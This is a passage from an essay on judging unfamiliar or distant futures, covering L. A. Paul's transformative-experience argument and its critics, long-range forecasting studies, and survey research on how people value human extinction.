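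The experiment was small and was about a five-minute date rather than a career. The women also attended the same university and rated the same man within a short time, while surgeons differ in specialty, hospital and family life. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, gave a similar result.

Asking several surgeons would be better than asking one. Suppose surgeons' ratings of how much they enjoy the job have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the brother's rating would be like that of a random member of this group. If he uses one surgeon's rating as his forecast, his typical error will be √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.4 points. If he uses the average of ten, it will be √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 1.05. Asking more people can't bring the error below 1 point, because his enjoyment may differ from the average surgeon's.

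What he asks also matters. If he asks surgeons "Are you glad you became a surgeon?", they will think about being surgeons, and many will feel proud. He is more likely to learn about the parts of the job he hasn't imagined if he asks "How was last Tuesday?" The surgeons he meets on the ward will mostly be people who liked the job enough to stay or who have been changed by years of surgery, so he should also find some who left.

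## Evaluating lives that would change us and futures beyond our own lifetime

The brother and his girlfriend are thinking about having a child, and no number of surgeons' answers about last Tuesday will help him decide. Parents tell him it is exhausting, expensive and the best thing they have ever done, and he can repeat this without really knowing what they mean. He also suspects that a child would change what he wants, including how much he wants to be a surgeon.

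In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make decisions like this rationally, at least not in the way they usually try to. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like and she couldn't have learned this otherwise. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or her point of view. Falling in love for the first time can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. In Paul's best-known example, as told in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Dracula arrives at midnight and gives you a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire. His charming minions all think the choice is easy.

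### A gap where the value should go

For the brother, the argument goes like this:

1. He wants to decide by what life as a parent would be like for him.
2. He can't know what it would be like until he is a parent.
3. If he doesn't know what it would be like, he can't rationally judge how much he would value it.
4. If he can't judge its value, he can't rationally choose between having a child and not having one.
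5. Having a child may also change the preferences by which he would judge it.

The usual theory of rational choice tells him to pick the option with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …

Each U is his utility for one possible outcome, or how much he values it, and each p is the probability of that outcome. Suppose staying childless is worth 0.6 to him. He can estimate the probability that a child would be healthy or sleep badly, but he has no U to multiply by that probability. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) calls this a gap in our model for making the decision.

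He could avoid the gap by deciding on other grounds, such as his girlfriend's wishes or the cost of a bigger flat. According to *Rational transformative decision-making*, several philosophers think that such known values are often enough to rank the options. Paul replies that what an experience is like can always outweigh them. The cost of a flat matters little if fatherhood turns out to be the best or the worst thing in his life. The paper suggests that someone who wants the new life could use his experience of earlier transformative choices to limit this risk. That won't help much if he has made only one or two such choices, none of them like having a child.

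### Building an unknown experience from known ones

The claim that someone without children can't know what parenthood is like has a long history. Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's argument that having an experience is the best way, and perhaps the only way, to know what it is like. She thinks fewer experiences are beyond imagination than Paul does, because skilled imaginers can use what she calls scaffolding to imagine experiences they have never had, including some radically different from their own.

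The brother has worked night shifts, loved a small niece and sat up with a sick dog. He could combine these memories to imagine a bad night with a baby, much as Barron's volunteers seemed to combine memories of tea and jelly, and the result might be fairly close. It would help him less if loving one's own child is unlike anything he has experienced.

Kind also regards imagination as a skill in 3:16's *The Compatibilist Imagination*, which suggests that some people are much better at it than others and that practice might help. The brother could predict how he would feel after a weekend alone with his niece, spend the weekend with her, and compare. But he can't test the experience he most needs to imagine this way, so he could imagine it very skilfully, get it wrong, and not notice until the baby came.

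### Knowing the value without knowing the feeling

A stronger objection is that even if he can't imagine parenthood, he doesn't have to in order to judge its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how valuable it is. They don't know what extreme torture is like, but they would rationally refuse two dollars to undergo it.

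They find evidence about value in other people's testimony and behaviour, and in similar experiences of one's own. Their main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Nobody outside knows what happens in it, but entry is free and all of its thousands of customers say they greatly valued the experience, so it would clearly be reasonable to go in. Mixed testimony still supports an estimate. If half of those who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, someone who has never tried it should give each reaction a probability of 50 per cent.

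Dougherty and colleagues also point out that Paul's argument would rule out ordinary choices. Accepting a first date carries some chance of leading to parenthood. If people couldn't choose rationally without knowing what parenthood would be worth to them, nobody could rationally accept a date or even leave the house.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew turns this kind of evidence into a calculation. In a method that Pettigrew calls the Fine-Graining Response, the brother splits "becoming a father" into several outcomes according to how much he would value it. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would be worth 0.9 to him, a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth 0.6, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be worth 0.2. The expected utility is

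0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67

This is higher than the 0.6 for staying childless, so he should have the child. His ignorance about his own feelings is now an ordinary uncertainty, like not knowing whether it will rain.

This calculation handles aversion to the unknown less well. Suppose a man would accept a familiar gamble but turns down fatherhood, which has the same odds and values, because he doesn't know what it would be like. The calculation treats the two options as identical, so by its standard he is inconsistent, though his caution isn't obviously irrational.

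Paul's main answer, which Pettigrew calls the Authenticity Reply, is about the kind of choice a person wants to make. If the brother chooses from a table of other people's satisfaction, he decides about his life as an insurance company might, without having looked at the life from the inside and found that he wants it. Paul says that experiences that would change us leave us without an "internal guide".

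This reply is convincing only if the aim is to choose with a certain kind of understanding. If the brother mainly wants a life he will be glad of, losing that guide matters less, because people also misjudge ordinary events when they imagine how they will feel. Other people's reports can be more accurate, even for a five-minute date. Paul has shown that we can't make some decisions by clearly picturing the life ahead, but this doesn't show that those decisions can't be reasonable.

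### Which preferences should decide

Testimony works best in the Mystery Closet because the customers seem to come out with much the same preferences they took in. Becoming a vampire, however, changes a person's preferences. If the bite makes people love being vampires, vampires will say in a survey that they like their lives, however bad those lives would look to anyone else. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious", in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, because the experience can change the preferences as well as reveal the values.

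The salt-starved rats are a small-scale example of how this could happen. Their response to the lever reversed when their bodies changed state. A rat that simulated salt water the day before the injections would presumably have scored it as horrible, and that score would have been right at the time. If becoming a parent similarly changes what someone responds to, a man who isn't yet a father could imagine fatherhood perfectly and still score it wrongly.

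In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, a 2014 blog post, Pettigrew asks which utilities a person should use when he knows that his current ones will soon reverse. Standard theory has no rule for this. Suppose the brother now values staying childless at 0.7 and being a father at 0.4. If he has a child, he will come to value being a father at 0.9; otherwise his values will stay the same.

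| Weight given to his later preferences | Child | No child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.70 |

He should have the child only if his later preferences get more than 60 per cent of the weight. He can't work out from the table how much weight to give them, and using the table also means assuming that a 0.9 by his later preferences is worth the same as a 0.9 by his present ones.

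Pettigrew thinks some cases favour the present utilities, some favour the future ones, and some require both. A teenager who is bored by pensions should probably give weight to what she will want later, but someone whom a cult would brainwash into loving its leader probably shouldn't. The brother would have to decide which of these cases fatherhood resembles. He can't decide by how satisfied he would be later, since the cult member may be very satisfied too. I find no reply to Paul here as good as the replies about missing values. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, also leave open whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences someone has beforehand.

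Paul proposes asking whether one wants to discover the new life, whatever it turns out to be like. This question suits a traveller better than a prospective parent, who might be curious about fatherhood and still have good reason not to have a child out of curiosity.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Unlike the brother, who will find out what fatherhood is like if he chooses it, nobody alive today will experience the year 2300. Someone who values a future that distant may be wrong about what will happen, or may imagine the right events and respond to them badly. In either case, she won't live to have the experience that would show her the mistake.

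Most evidence about how well people predict facts comes from forecasts that cover much less than a lifetime. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) revisited predictions they had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged whether various borders would change. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988, including 4 experts on nuclear proliferation. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 experts on proliferation and 9 on borders.

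Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. For comparison, they calculated the score for always forecasting the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

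| Topic and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | True frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with the horizon, partly because more happens in 25 years than in 5. Rare events are easier to score well on, and the share of border questions that ended in a change rose from 10 to 23 per cent. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a 2024 commentary by the same team, used a measure that avoids much of this problem. It measures how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Proliferation experts' scores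 fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

So foresight fades at different rates for different subjects. The commentary suggests that getting a nuclear bomb has a few definite requirements, such as technical means and leaders who want one, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the results, because they deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Extrapolating from these results to the year 2300 would be very speculative.

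### Larger numbers in the same picture

Suppose someone knew for certain that a flood in 2300 would kill 10,000 people. She would probably picture the same flooded street if the number were 10 million, and the picture would make her feel about equally bad. In a study that William Desvousges and colleagues published in the early 1990s, people said they would pay about 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and other people offered hardly more to save 200,000.

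Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other half.

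The world has about 8,000 times as many people as that city. People who had already taken this into account wouldn't have needed the comparison, so the fall suggests that many hadn't. The fall could also come from a hint in the question, since someone who has just said 15 per cent for a city may feel obliged to say less for the world.

The comparison made no significant difference to how people divided resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education. Caring little about a number is a mistake only if the number should affect the decision, and people may have had good reasons for their choices, such as concern for those alive now or doubt that anyone could find measures that work. Coleman and colleagues didn't examine either possibility closely.

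### Extinction with and without a reminder

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out whether people care about the future lost to extinction or only about the deaths. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second would end human history.

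*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports tests of this with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Schubert and colleagues replaced the wars with catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 per cent of people, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who rated no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad.

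Each group was randomly assigned a different version. One was about zebras, and another was about people becoming unable to have children instead of dying. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last version described that future as very long and better than today in every way, with no war, crime or sadness.

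| Version | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| No more children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good, long future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Every other version differed significantly from the plain one among British participants, and the same was true among Americans except for the version about children.

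Leaving out people who gave another ranking could have distorted the comparison, because 83 per cent of the British group with the plain version gave the expected ranking, compared with 78 per cent of the group with the reminder. But even if everyone left out had thought extinction no worse than most of the plain group did, the gap would remain, at 19 per cent in the plain group and 39 per cent in the reminder group.

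Schubert and colleagues think people's answers to the plain version may not be their considered views. In that version, people seem to picture the victims, and the death of 80 per cent looks nearly as terrible as the death of everyone. The reminder stated only what the case already implied. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Among people already devoted to preventing extinction, 24 of 28 found it uniquely bad without any reminder.

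I think this is fair evidence that many people had overlooked the future, but weaker evidence of what they would conclude after thinking it through. The reminder was one-sided, and asking people to think about the survivors' grief instead might have moved them the other way. People who devote themselves to preventing extinction have usually heard Parfit's argument, and those who rejected it have mostly chosen other work.

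The version with the very good future is even harder to interpret. It describes a wonderful future as well as reminding people that there is one, so they could reasonably answer differently. In a separate American study, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The 77 per cent therefore shows how people value a future that most of them don't expect.

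A considered value should outlast the scene that brought it out. Researchers could give everyone both reminders, let them argue for an hour, and ask the plain question a month later. If the higher figure lasted, it would be much easier to believe that the reminder had helped people find out what they valued. If it fell back to a quarter, the higher figure probably came from the scene.

### Nobody to report back

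The agent in the corridor learned that the door was false when it walked into a wall. A parent who expected bliss is similarly corrected when the baby wakes them at three in the morning. But someone can imagine the twenty-fourth century every day for fifty years, and no experience will ever contradict her. If imagining does train stored value, the value she stores for that future will come to match whatever scene she imagines.

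Checking forecasts made long ago is a partial substitute, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many are too vague to judge and that others depend on figures nobody reliably collects any more. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within a century, a question that may not be settled until 2097. Proliferation experts gave an average of 40 per cent and the others 42 per cent.

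Argument doesn't seem to replace experience either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and skilled general forecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months and offered rewards for sharing their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much.

Even a perfect forecast would correct only a person's factual beliefs. If she cares too little about a flood in 2300, she can't learn to care more by living through it. The people who could tell her what it was like won't be born for centuries, and after human extinction there would be nobody to describe it.

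### Principles and the cases that test them

One response is to stop relying on imagined scenes and use explicit principles, such as counting every death equally or multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. A 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people then counts as 100 lives, which is worth more than saving one person for certain, whichever is easier to picture and however the options are described.

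Principles also help where intuition has no feel for time. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, independently of earlier years. The chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4 per cent

Tetlock and colleagues contrast this with two shortcuts. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100 per cent, and averaging them gives 1 per cent. Their forecasters' estimates were closer to the formula than to addition, but most who began with a risk of 10 per cent or more raised it too little for the longer periods.

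Learning a principle may not change people's priorities. Coleman and colleagues gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying likelihood by consequences, and 85 per cent of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The trained group gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did, but they did estimate it as less likely, with a median of 5 per cent against 12 per cent.

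People also test principles on imagined cases, such as Parfit's three outcomes and the flood, and this creates a deeper difficulty. Schubert and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Suppose a doctor can either save 1,000 patients today or lower the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion. If the principle is to maximize the expected number of lives saved, the second option is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10,000 lives, so the doctor should let the patients die. Most people who imagine the ward will think the principle is wrong, rather than their reaction.

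They could be right. Coleman and colleagues mention other rules that give more weight to avoiding risk or to precaution, and we can't use multiplication to decide whether it is better than those rules. We also can't use it to decide whether anything is lost when a happy person never exists. In Schubert and colleagues' American study, people asked whether a new happy person makes the world better gave answers close to the middle of the scale.

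This doesn't mean that every judgement about an imagined case deserves as much trust as every principle. A judgement that stays the same when someone changes the wording, or adds a fact that people already knew, deserves more trust than one that changes. It is also reasonable to work out a principle on cases people can grasp, such as a choice between saving two injured strangers and saving one, and then apply it to billions, as children learn addition with apples. But addition works the same way for large numbers, and nobody has shown that the value of lives does too.

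Anyone can test the formula used for the risk of nuclear war by repeatedly rolling a die ten times and checking whether at least one six turns up in about 84 per cent of the attempts. No similar experiment exists for the claim that a death in 2300 matters as much as a death today.
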